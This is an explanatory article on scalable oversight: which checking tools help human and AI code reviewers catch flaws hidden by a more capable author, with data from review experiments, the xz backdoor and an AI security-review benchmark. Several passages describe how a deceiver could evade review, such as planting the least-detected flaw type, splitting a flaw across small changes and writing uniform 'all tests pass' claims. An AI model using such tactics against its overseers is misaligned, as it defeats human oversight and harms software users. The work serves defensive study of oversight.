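# Which checking tools help a weak overseer catch a capable deceiver

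## What a weak overseer needs from a tool, and how to measure it

Scalable oversight is the study of how a person or an AI system can judge work that it could not reliably have produced itself. A judge in this position is a *weak overseer*. Software projects already face this problem, because AI coding agents (systems that read a codebase, edit it and run commands on their own) now submit changes to them, and somebody has to decide whether to accept each change. Code is also a convenient test case for oversight, because an overseer can often settle a dispute about a program by running it when reading it isn't enough.

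The author writes the change, the overseer accepts or rejects it, and a wrong decision usually harms a user of the software, who never sees the change. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to make one of Django's database filters refuse any setting other than true or false. An AI agent edited the right part of the code, added a guard that compares the setting with the two permitted values, and wrote a new test. The patch looks finished, and agents tend to hand over such work with a confident summary. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the guard lets 1 through, and the patch failed the project's official test. An overseer who had forgotten this about Python would probably have accepted the change.

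Overseers who review code work with a few standard objects. A *diff* lists, line by line, what a change adds and removes. A *pull request* combines the diff with a written description and asks the project's maintainers to merge it. A *test suite* is a collection of small programs that each run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment where the overseer can run untrusted code and watch what it does without endangering anything outside. A *verification affordance*, or tool for short, is anything the overseer can do to check the work, such as reading the diff, running the test suite or asking a second reviewer.

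The Django agent made an honest mistake. A *capable deceiver* is a human or AI author who is more able than the overseer and wants a harmful flaw to get through. We need a way to measure how much a tool helps against such an author, and the obvious measure is a bad one.

### Catching defects without rejecting everything

The measures below mostly follow Guo and colleagues, who let a reviewer accept, reject or declare itself uncertain.

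| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of defective submissions that the overseer rejects or repairs |
| Miss rate | Share of defective submissions that the overseer accepts |
| False-alarm rate | Share of acceptable submissions that the overseer rejects |
| Abstention | A decision of "uncertain", which leaves the case to someone or something else |
| Coverage | Share of all submissions that the overseer decides |
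| Risk | Share of those decisions that are wrong |
| Marginal value | Change in catch rate from adding one tool to those already in use, at the same false-alarm rate |

The denominators include abstentions. If ten changes are defective and the overseer rejects six, accepts one and abstains on three, the catch rate is 60% and the miss rate is 10%.

An overseer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100% but is useless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a rule that anyone with a large red nose is a clown, which identifies every clown but also misidentifies Rudolph the reindeer as one. Any detector can catch more by lowering its threshold for raising an alarm, but it will also raise more false alarms. Plotting the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes gives a curve from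 (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. A good tool raises this curve, so the overseer catches more at the same false-alarm rate, while a tool that only makes the overseer more suspicious moves the overseer to another point on the same curve.

An experiment can easily confuse the two. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The models were always shown the customer review that exposed the error. The experimenters varied the recommender's account of its own work, from none to a step-by-step walkthrough that claimed to have double-checked the requirement at issue. When the reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they described, the fullest account would look slightly helpful if judged by catch rate alone, which rose from 99% to 100%,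 but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%.

Chen and colleagues separate skill from suspicion with two quantities from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. Write *H* for the catch rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate, and *z* for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

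Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how far apart good and bad work look to the overseer. The criterion (*c*) measures the overseer's threshold for rejecting work, and more negative values mean it rejects more readily. Across the four levels of detail, *d′* stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7 (after a standard correction for extreme rates), while *c* went from −0.94 to −1.58, so the models rejected work more readily but were no better at telling good from bad.

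This is the reason for the last clause in the definition of marginal value. If a tool only moves the overseer's criterion, an instruction to be stricter would have the same effect without the tool. Few experiments hold the false-alarm rate fixed, however. Guo and colleagues use a looser test, which counts new evidence as a gain if catches rise without more false alarms, or false alarms fall without fewer catches. When both rates rise, whether the evidence helps depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with half the items flawed, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

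Abstention eases this trade-off if a better check exists for the doubtful cases. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) formalizes this choice. A reviewer that uses few resources scores each piece of work between 0 and 1. The best policy is to reject work below a lower threshold, accept work above an upper one, and send everything in between to a more resource-intensive check. The result assumes that the reviewer's scores are calibrated, so that about 80% of the work scored 0.8 is correct. Calibration alone is not enough. If one change in a thousand is bad, a reviewer that scores every change 0.999 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the overseer tell bad changes from good ones.

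### When sabotage is rare

Suppose 10,000 changes arrive and 10 of them are sabotaged. A reviewer with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate sounds respectable. It flags 9 of the 10 bad changes. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 good ones, which is about 500. The chance that a flagged change is really bad is therefore

9 ÷ (9 + 499.5) ≈ 1.8%.

People who hear only the 90% and the 5% tend to guess far higher because they neglect how rare the thing was, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*. Raising the reviewer's catch rate to 100% would barely help, since 10 real flags among 510 is still about 2%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the share of flags that are real to 3.5%, and that rate would have to fall to roughly 0.09% for half of all flags to be real.

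Axelsson worked through the same problem for software that scans computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small installation that writes a million log records a day, about twenty of which come from intruders. Even a detector that never misses needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would keep responding to them. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most detectors that do not rely on signatures of known attacks still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100.

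The invented figures for code are close to real ones. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, interviewed people who maintain or study the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which Python programmers download shared code. Each week PyPI received about 20,000 new releases, and administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. That is again one in a thousand, counting only detected malware. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. At a minute per report, the real malware already took all of that time, and a 5% false-alarm rate would have added nearly 17 hours. The administrators considered even 0.01% too high, and the scanners that Vu and colleagues measured had rates of 15% or more. The volume has not shrunk since. PyPI (2025) counted over 3.9 million new files that year,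 and its staff processed more than 2,000 malware reports.

*MalGuard* (2025) describes a newer, better scanner for the same repository. It scanned all 64,348 packages uploaded over about five weeks and flagged 144, of which human reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were harmless test uploads, and a few were pranks. So nearly four in five flags were real, and the false-alarm rate was about 0.05%. The catch rate is unknown because nobody checked the other 64,000 or so packages by hand. Field studies often leave it unknown, so a tool whose flags are mostly real may still miss a lot of sabotage.

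A tool can be useful even when few of its flags are real, provided it is practical to run a second check on everything it flags. In the worked example, the reviewer flags about 509 of 10,000 changes, including nine of the ten bad ones. Suppose a second check with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate goes over those 509. It would leave about 8 bad changes and 5 good ones, which a person can read in an afternoon. This calculation assumes that the second check errs independently of the first, which is often false.

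The break-even point in Chen and colleagues' experiment also depends on how rare flaws are. They put it at fifteen false alarms per missed error when half the items were flawed. With the same error rates but one flawed item in a thousand, it would be about 15,000.

Human overseers also get worse at finding things as those things become rarer. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets that searchers missed. Here too, much of the change seems to come from a shift in the searchers' criterion for reporting a target, since *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that catches and false alarms fall together. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect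 with probe trials* calls it stubborn. An experiment in which half the code samples are defective therefore probably overstates how well human reviewers would do when defects are rare. The effect need not carry over to AI reviewers, because a language model that judges each change afresh has no memory of a long run of clean ones.

### Accidental and planted defects

All of these rates depend on the population of defects as well as the tool. An *accidental defect* is an honest mistake. A *planted defect* is a flaw that someone put in on purpose and meant to escape review.

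Security engineers have long distinguished random failures from those caused by an adversary. Ordinary reliability work deals with Murphy's computer, where things go wrong at random. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes Satan's computer as one where an intelligent adversary makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time, again and again. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, discuss cryptographic protocols, which may consist of only two to five messages and yet kept turning out to be broken years after publication. They attribute this to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will.

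Suppose a tool catches 95% of memory errors and 20% of logic errors, and honest mistakes are 90% memory errors and 10% logic errors. Its catch rate on honest work is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%. Honest authors keep making the same mix of mistakes after the overseer installs the tool, but a deceiver who knows about it plants a logic error, which the tool catches only 20% of the time. When authors adapt, the right figure for ranking tools is this worst-case catch rate, not the average.

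Published experiments differ considerably in how freely an author can move defects to avoid detection, and many use accidental defects. Guo and colleagues' main set consists of 154 attempts by the model GPT-5.4 to resolve real software issues. The official tests marked 101 of them as defective, and in 76 of those the fault was an omission. Results on such a set apply to honest authors, and extending them to deceivers requires a separate argument.

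In other experiments, researchers insert the defects themselves. Guo and colleagues deleted one necessary piece from each of 34 correct patches, and Chen and colleagues substituted a restaurant that failed one of the customer's requirements. The experimenters therefore know exactly what is wrong, but nobody selected these flaws to get past a particular reviewer. For judging how well a tool works against a deceiver, they are closer to accidents.

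Malware from public repositories was written by people who meant harm, but a collection of known malware contains only what somebody caught. The PyPI maintainers whom Vu and colleagues interviewed wanted scanners for frequent, low-effort attacks, and assumed that a sophisticated attacker could always get around them. A high catch rate on such a collection is therefore mainly evidence that a tool catches careless attackers.

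That leaves red-teaming, in which the experimenters ask a person or a model to hide a flaw from a specified overseer. Research on AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely out of a model that might be working against its users, relies on this design. Of these designs, only red-teaming lets the author respond to the tool, and only if the experimenters allow it. To measure the tool's marginal value, they must run the contest without the tool and then with it, telling the author about the tool before the second round. If they reuse the first round's flaws, they measure how the tool performs against an author who didn't know about it.

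### Testimony and checked evidence

*Testimony* is whatever the author says about the work: the summary, the code comments, the messages attached to each change, and the report that the tests passed. The overseer starts with it for most pull requests, and it is usually accurate. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' descriptions generally agree in meaning with their diffs. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) applied a scoring rule to 23,247 pull requests by five AI agents. The rule marked 1.7% as seriously inconsistent. The true share may well be higher, because the rule found only 55% of the inconsistent descriptions in a sample they had labelled by hand. Among 432 faulty descriptions that they sorted by type, the most common fault, at 45%, was claiming changes that the diff did not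 contain.

Nothing suggests that these agents were trying to deceive anyone. The figures show how often testimony fails by accident, and they give an overseer good reason to rely on it, which is what a deceiver would want. Suppose honest authors write "all tests pass" on 95% of their good changes and 30% of their defective ones. The phrase is then about three times as likely to accompany a good change as a defective one, so reading it should roughly triple the overseer's odds that the change is sound. A deceiver writes it on every change, good or defective, so from a deceiver it should not change the odds. The overseer sees the same words in both cases and cannot tell which kind of author wrote them.

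Independently checked evidence does not depend on the author's honesty in this way. Guo and colleagues call evidence "grounded" only if it is backed by a check that the reviewing side ran itself, such as a test run or a sound automatic analysis of the code. This excludes testimony and notes that somebody has merely organised, such as a list of requirements the patch seems to cover. Organised notes are easy to mistake for verification, but weak reviewers in the study's experiment judged far better with official test results than with organised but unchecked notes.

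Doing one's own research doesn't always catch errors either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4, told them the model was usually but not always right, and let them look things up online. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The model's errors were unintentional, so no one had set up the search to mislead participants.

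A *decisive check* must meet two conditions: the overseer runs it independently of the author, and its result settles the disputed question. The Django patch, which came with a test written by the agent, shows why the second condition matters. An overseer who ran that test would not have to trust the agent's word for the result, but would still have to trust the agent's choice of what to test.

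## People reading code

Reading the diff is the oldest way to check a code change and still the most common. Other tools add to it, so their marginal value depends on how much a person catches by reading alone. In controlled experiments, detection rates for reading alone have ranged from 3% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from whether reviewers were looking for the kind of flaw present and would have recognised it.

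Nearly all of these experiments measure detection, meaning whether the reviewer pointed out the flaw. A catch also requires somebody to reject or repair the change, and open-source developers sometimes leave reviewers' security concerns unfixed. The detection rates below therefore slightly overstate how often flaws are caught.

### Careful reading of short programs

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in three programs each, using a different method for each program. The programs came from a set of four, which were 145 to 365 lines long and had 34 known faults in total. For *code reading*, participants worked out what each small piece of a program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. For *functional testing*,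 they chose inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing its code. For *structural testing*, they read the code and chose inputs that would execute every statement in it.

Readers found 54% of the faults on average, functional testers 55% and structural testers 41%. The professionals did best when reading, about 16 percentage points ahead of the other two methods, even though they mostly used functional testing in their jobs. The methods also found different faults. Readers found nearly half of the interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, while testers found between a quarter and a third. Functional testers found two thirds of the faults in the order of a program's steps, while readers found 43%. Adding functional testing to reading should therefore help more than you would expect from their nearly equal totals.

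The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults but had found 50%. Readers judged their own success better than the others did. Their estimates correlated strongly with their results (0.79), while the functional testers' estimates did not correlate with their results. A reader who feels unsure about a program therefore has some reason to abstain.

Participants read under good conditions, with a full specification and about three hours for each program. The code had no comments, which Basili and Selby considered a worst case for readers, though they added that a reader could ignore comments that seemed suspect. A deceiver's comments are only unverified claims, so a reader loses less by not having them. In two of the programs, all the faults were honest mistakes from the original development. The other two also contained faults inserted as typical examples. These detection rates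 therefore apply mainly to accidental defects.

Older industrial figures look better. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes an IBM project in which formal inspection, a structured process that includes a meeting to go through the code, found 82% of the product's known defects. Inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines, compared with 8 for unit tests. But the 82% is a share of known defects, so any that everyone missed would not lower it. Most organisations have since replaced formal inspection with a lighter process in which a colleague reads the diff when convenient and leaves comments.

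### Security flaws

A program with a security flaw may still meet its whole specification, so comparing the two won't necessarily expose the flaw. Reviewers also seldom discuss security. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of review comments address it. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a study in which 75% of the defects reviewers found affected how easily developers could maintain the code, not what it did. Yet the security foundation OWASP calls secure code review probably the single most effective way to find security bugs early, as *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) notes. Developers in the same study said that most companies expect them to ensure security during review but don't train them to do it.

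In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested what such reviewers notice. Without mentioning security beforehand, they asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. Eighty people got a version with an SQL injection flaw, a textbook vulnerability that lets text typed by a user run as part of a database command. The other 66 got a version that accepted a negative number of holiday days, so an employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money. Both flaws came from failing to check an input, and the code on the screen contained everything needed to spot either one.

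Fifty-two of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw, which is arguably simpler. Most who found the SQL injection said that it was common or that they had seen it before. Reviewers seem to have relied more on recognising a familiar pattern than on working out what the code would do with a strange input. That is a serious weakness against a capable deceiver, who has no reason to plant a textbook flaw.

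Reviewers paid to look for security flaws still miss them. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a Berkeley dissertation, describes an experiment in which 30 hired reviewers examined a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. Overall effectiveness was low and varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted it. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill was probably a difference in how readily they reported something.

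Other studies find that expertise matters. Basili and Selby's most advanced professionals found more faults than the rest, and in the older inspection research, reviewers' expertise was a better predictor of how many defects they found than any variation in the process. Differences in the kind of experience may explain the disagreement. In the holiday experiment, years of professional development made no significant difference, but people who often reviewed code, or who habitually thought about vulnerabilities when writing it, did better.

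### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

The easiest aid to provide is an instruction. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line Java change that registered users for a web service. The change contained two flaws: an error message that wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file, and a hash function (used here to scramble stored passwords) that security engineers had long considered broken. Thirty-three people received no special instructions. Another 41 learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and got a definition of a vulnerability.

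Of the 33 people who did not get the instruction, one found the password in the log and seven found the hash function. Of the 41 who did, 19 found the password and 25 found the hash function. The researchers report that their security instructions increased detection eightfold, but that figure is an odds ratio. The simple instruction raised the detection rate across the two flaws from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times.

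In the 2021 experiment, the researchers had similarly told participants after the first review that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. The table combines the two experiments. In the first two rows, the same people looked twice, and the last column shows what they had found by the end. The other two rows compare separate groups.

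| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% |
| Negative number accepted | 21% | 32% |
| Password written to a log | 3% | 46% |
| Outdated hash function | 21% | 61% |

The prompt helped with all four flaws but least with the negative number. Of the 52 people who had missed it, seven found it after the prompt, compared with 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection. Some had been checking other things the first time, which a prompt fixes, but it does little for a reviewer who doesn't know what the flaw looks like. Eight people who missed the negative number said they had mistaken an ordinary bug in the same change for the vulnerability. The researchers had added that bug to check whether reviewers were paying attention.

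A deceiver choosing among these four flaws would do best with the password in the log if reviewers were unprompted, since 3% of them found it, and with the negative number if they were prompted, since 32% found it. By this rough calculation, the prompt raises the worst-case detection rate from 3% to 32%, a large increase for one sentence of instructions. However, a real author would have many more flaws to choose from.

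We also don't know how much of the gain is skill, because every participant received flawed code and neither experiment could measure whether the prompt raised the false-alarm rate too. We don't know how long the effect would last in someone who reads the same instruction above every change and almost never finds a flaw.

*Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* tested a vaguer nudge in a preregistered experiment (one whose plan was fixed in advance) with 124 freelance developers. Before the review, the researchers primed each developer to think in terms of one of three social identities, which made no significant difference to the review. Telling people directly what to look for seems to be what matters.

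### Checklists

A checklist should help where a prompt falls short, because it can list flaws the reviewer would not have thought of. Braz and colleagues tested this in the 2022 experiment with two more groups, both of which received the security instruction. One group also received a checklist of 22 questions adapted from OWASP's, and the other received a shorter list of seven questions, all relevant to the change. Both lists included items that pointed to the two flaws, and two security engineers had confirmed beforehand that those items could help a reviewer find them.

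Neither list significantly improved on the instruction alone. In each of the three groups, 46% found the password in the log. For the hash function, the figures were 61% with the instruction alone, 57% with the long checklist and 68% with the short one. Since each group had only 35 to 41 members, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, perhaps even 20 percentage points. But the short list was close to an ideal case, because the researchers knew which flaws were present when they wrote it, while an overseer facing a deceiver has to write the list without knowing that.

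Lack of knowledge may again be part of the explanation. Participants who had the instruction but missed the hash function mostly said they didn't know enough. A checklist can remind reviewers to check the hash function, but someone who believes the function is a good one will tick the box.

Earlier research on formal inspection is also mixed. Braz and colleagues cite one study in which students using a checklist found more defects and reported half as many false positives, and several others in which a checklist made no significant difference. A checklist may still help an organisation that needs every reviewer to look at the same things. But there is little evidence that it helps reviewers catch planted flaws, and an author who has read the list knows which flaws not to plant.

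### Showing the tests first

Some developers prefer to read a change's tests before its main code, because the tests show what the code is supposed to do. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) had 92 developers complete 154 reviews, randomly showing them the tests first, the main code first, or only the main code. The changes came from an open-source game and contained bugs, most of them inserted by the researchers, as well as poorly written passages that would make the code harder to maintain.

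Reviewers who saw the tests first found the same share of bugs in the main code as other reviewers. They found more bugs in the tests and fewer maintainability problems in the main code, so the order mostly shifted their attention. Many developers the researchers later surveyed did not want to give the tests much attention because they considered the main code more important.

Finding more bugs in the tests could help a weak overseer, because a faulty test can let a bad change through. But when the code's author also wrote the tests, as in the Django example, a reviewer who reads the tests first starts from the author's choice of what to test.

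### Smaller changes

Asking authors for smaller changes seems an obvious improvement, and observational evidence supports it. *Does Order Matter?* reports that larger pull requests, measured by either lines or files, are associated with less effective review, and that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change. Both findings would be expected if reviewers get tired.

The evidence does not show how much an overseer would gain by splitting up a large change. Large changes may be hard to review because of their size, or because difficult and urgent work tends to produce them. A reviewer who sees one piece at a time may also never see how the pieces act together. A size limit therefore protects against a flaw in the last file of a long diff, but much less against an author patient enough to spread a flaw across several small changes.

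### The xz backdoor

The best-documented defect planted during ordinary maintenance is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a free data-compression package that most Linux systems include. Releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, from early 2024, contained it. The backdoor could have let an attacker into affected machines through the program that handles remote logins. A contributor using the name Jia Tan added it after doing useful work on the project for years and becoming one of its maintainers. *CyberDual* (2026), a study of how much effort an AI agent would need for such an attack, puts the human effort at more than two years.

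Nobody caught it by reviewing the change. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring performance and needed a machine with little else running. He noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time, even when they failed. A login attempt that had taken about 0.3 seconds now took about 0.8. He also remembered that some weeks earlier, after a routine software update, Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory misuse, had reported odd errors during automated tests of PostgreSQL.

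Freund traced the extra time to the xz compression library and then examined the package. On 29 March he published his findings on a public security mailing list, adding that he was not a security researcher. The affected releases had reached the development versions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

Freund did read code, but only after his measurements had narrowed the search to one library. This gave him a large advantage over someone reading every change to every package on a Linux system. His evidence also did not depend on the author's honesty. Richard Jones, an engineer at Red Hat, later recalled that he and his colleagues had seen a similar symptom, Valgrind errors in the new version, but had worked on fixing them with Jia Tan, who had caused them.

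Jia Tan was a maintainer and could publish releases without another person's approval. The project therefore had little independent review, and it would be wrong to conclude that attentive reviewers read the backdoor and missed it. The released package also differed from the code in the public repository, so reading every change there would not have covered everything users installed. An overseer has to check that the released code matches the code that was reviewed.

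The case can't be used to estimate a catch rate because, like a collection of known malware, it leaves out whatever was never found. Luck also played a large part in Freund's discovery. The backdoor slowed logins by half a second, and he happened to be taking measurements in which a delay that small mattered. He would have had no reason to investigate a flaw without such a side effect.

### Why the experiments probably flatter reviewers

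None of the controlled experiments above involved an author who was trying to get a flaw past the reviewer. The defects were honest mistakes, or the researchers inserted them as typical examples. The researchers used such defects because they needed to know where every flaw was to calculate a detection rate. They also needed flaws that only some reviewers would find to compare two ways of reviewing, since a flaw that nobody finds cannot show whether a checklist helps.

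The researchers therefore chose fairly visible flaws. Braz and colleagues selected the two flaws in their 2022 experiment partly because both were common, well recognised and discoverable with the OWASP checklist. Spadini and colleagues put more bugs into each change than real code usually has, because otherwise they would have needed many more participants. In *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment on whether file order affects review, participants were not told about the two inserted bugs. This is closer to real life but still does not test reviewers against an adversary.

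In other ways, the experiments may understate how much reviewers can catch. Most participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and Braz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be more attentive when they review changes to their own projects. Participants in the security experiments also could not run the code, generate tests or ask an AI system for a critique.

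I expect the choice of flaw to matter more than these. In the 2021 experiment, replacing one simple flaw with another in nearly the same code lowered detection from 65% to 21% among similar reviewers. The changes were also short and self-contained, and all of them were flawed. Real reviewers see mostly good changes, and they tend to miss a larger share of the bad ones when those are rare. The detection rates are therefore best read as optimistic estimates of what the same reviewers would catch from a deceiver.

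### Reviewers in 2026

The reviewers in these experiments had about 150 lines to read and no time limit. Working developers now have more code to review. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits from reports that human reviewers can't keep up.

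Half of the respondents said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before their organisation adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had become larger. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents, while 38% said review had become slower and 25% said it had become faster. Kerner also cites a survey by BairesDev, a company that sells software development services, in which 67% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-written code than a year earlier.

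In the LeadDev survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, while 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests. A reviewer who understands only the intent can catch a change whose purpose is wrong, but may miss a planted defect, which is more likely to be in the details.

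These are people's opinions of their own understanding, and the professionals Basili and Selby studied greatly overestimated theirs. Reviewers may also misdirect their effort, since 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. This check can remove the tool's false alarms, but a person who looks only at flagged code won't see the problems the tool missed.

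## AI reviewers reading code

AI models now read many code changes before a person does, or instead of one. They have improved a lot since early 2025, when GitHub's Copilot began offering automatic review. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested Copilot on code from seven collections of deliberately vulnerable software. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style. In one training application full of textbook vulnerabilities, it reviewed 1,011 files and left one comment, about a typo. By October 2026, the best models were finding about three quarters of the security flaws in a set of real changes to Firefox, OpenSSL and similar software.

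### How a reviewing agent works

A reviewing agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the program that gives the model its tools and returns their results to it until the review is finished. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. The agent receives the diff, the author's message and a copy of the whole repository with the change applied. It can open files, search them and run shell commands. It is instructed to start with the functions that the change touches, then follow their callers, the functions they call and the data they use. It looks for broken assumptions, such as a caller that still passes the old kind of value.

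The agent returns a list of findings, which may be empty. Each finding includes a location, an explanation, a bug type, a severity and a confidence level. The instructions also tell the agent not to treat the author's stated purpose for a change as evidence that it is safe, because that purpose is an unverified claim. This is a sensible precaution, since Yang and colleagues cite research in which the framing of a change biased language models' security reviews.

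The developers of an agent must also decide how readily it should report a problem. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its own pull requests. Its developers want it to report a finding only when the expected benefit outweighs the time a person spends checking it and the harm done by a false alarm. They accepted a somewhat lower catch rate because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Programmers changed their code after about 53% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that the comments are often useful, but a programmer can also change code to satisfy a mistaken comment.

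### SecPRBench

Yang and colleagues built SecPRBench from 265 real changes to nine widely used programs written in C, C++ or Rust, including Firefox, OpenSSL and V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Each change introduced a security flaw or, in seven cases, tried to remove one and failed. They traced each flaw back to the change that caused it and gave the agent that whole change, including unrelated edits, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly reversed security fixes. The median change touched four files and 173 lines.

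For most cases, the researchers confirmed the history by taking an input that triggers the flaw and running it on the program before the change, after the change and after the repair. The flaw had to appear only in the middle version. People decided 48 cases that automatic checks could not settle.

All of the flaws are accidental. The projects merged each change before anyone reported its flaw, so their own checks had missed it. That makes the set harder than one made up of bugs that reviewers caught at the time, though it leaves out flaws that nobody has found.

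| Model | Flaws found | Findings per change | Share of misses with a finding in a file that held the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 3.1 | 79% |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 3.1 | 62% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 3.6 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 2.6 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 2.2 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 1.7 | 54% |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 1.6 | 56% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 2.2 | 61% |

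The differences among the top four models are not statistically significant, but all four did much better than the rest on the harder flaws. Each of the four found about half of the flaws that only one to three other models found, while the rest each found between 5% and 19% of such flaws. Progress between versions was also fast. GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol had found. Still, 23 flaws were missed by all eight models.

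On average across the models, agents found 73% of memory errors but only 52% of logic errors. They found 70% of flaws whose explanation involved one file and 39% of those involving five or more, and a gap remained among diffs of similar size. These are correlations, and the flaws were accidental, but an overseer facing a deceiver should still plan around the lower figures because the deceiver chooses what kind of flaw to plant.

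In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but argued for a different mechanism. Naming the right file is easy because the diff nearly always includes it, but about half of these mistaken reports also named a function involved in the flaw. In another 22% of the misses, the agent reported nothing.

AI reviewers can flag the right file but misidentify the bug, as happened with a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data. The change left a request pointing to memory that the program would later free, so the program could keep using that memory after freeing it. All eight agents reported something in that file. Four said the program would never free the memory, which is nearly the opposite problem, and the three GPT agents called the faulty line a logic bug. An author who believed the four would add code to free the memory, and the request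 would probably still point to it afterward.

### How the judge credited a finding

A test can show that a program fails, but it can't check an explanation. Yang and colleagues therefore gave a judge, Claude Opus 5.5, a reference account of each flaw. Before seeing the agent's findings, the judge wrote down three to six conditions that distinguish the flaw from similar bugs nearby. It then checked whether any finding met them and whether the flaw was present in the code under review.

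In one case from Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, a change altered how a function numbers its tables, but an existing caller still used the old numbering. The judge would credit a report that explained this mismatch and how it leads to the wrong table, but not a general warning that the call might go out of bounds.

The judge, Opus, was also one of the models being tested, so it could have favoured its own reports. Replacing an earlier judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Opus changed the verdict on only seven of Opus's 265 reviews, four in Opus's favour and three against. The two judges agreed on 96.9% of all non-empty reports. The researchers checked 25 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Opus on 21.

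### Why SecPRBench has no false-alarm rate

Every change in the main set contains a known flaw, and a finding that doesn't match it may still describe another real bug. The benchmark also includes a repaired version of each change, which resembles an acceptable submission. The judge credits a finding only if the known flaw is present, so it credited none on the repaired versions. An agent that wrongly reported the removed flaw would get the same verdict as one that reported nothing.

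Depending on the model, the agents reported at least one problem in 60% to 97% of the repaired changes. An overseer who rejected every change with a reported problem would have rejected most of the repaired changes. We don't know how many of those rejections would have been mistakes.

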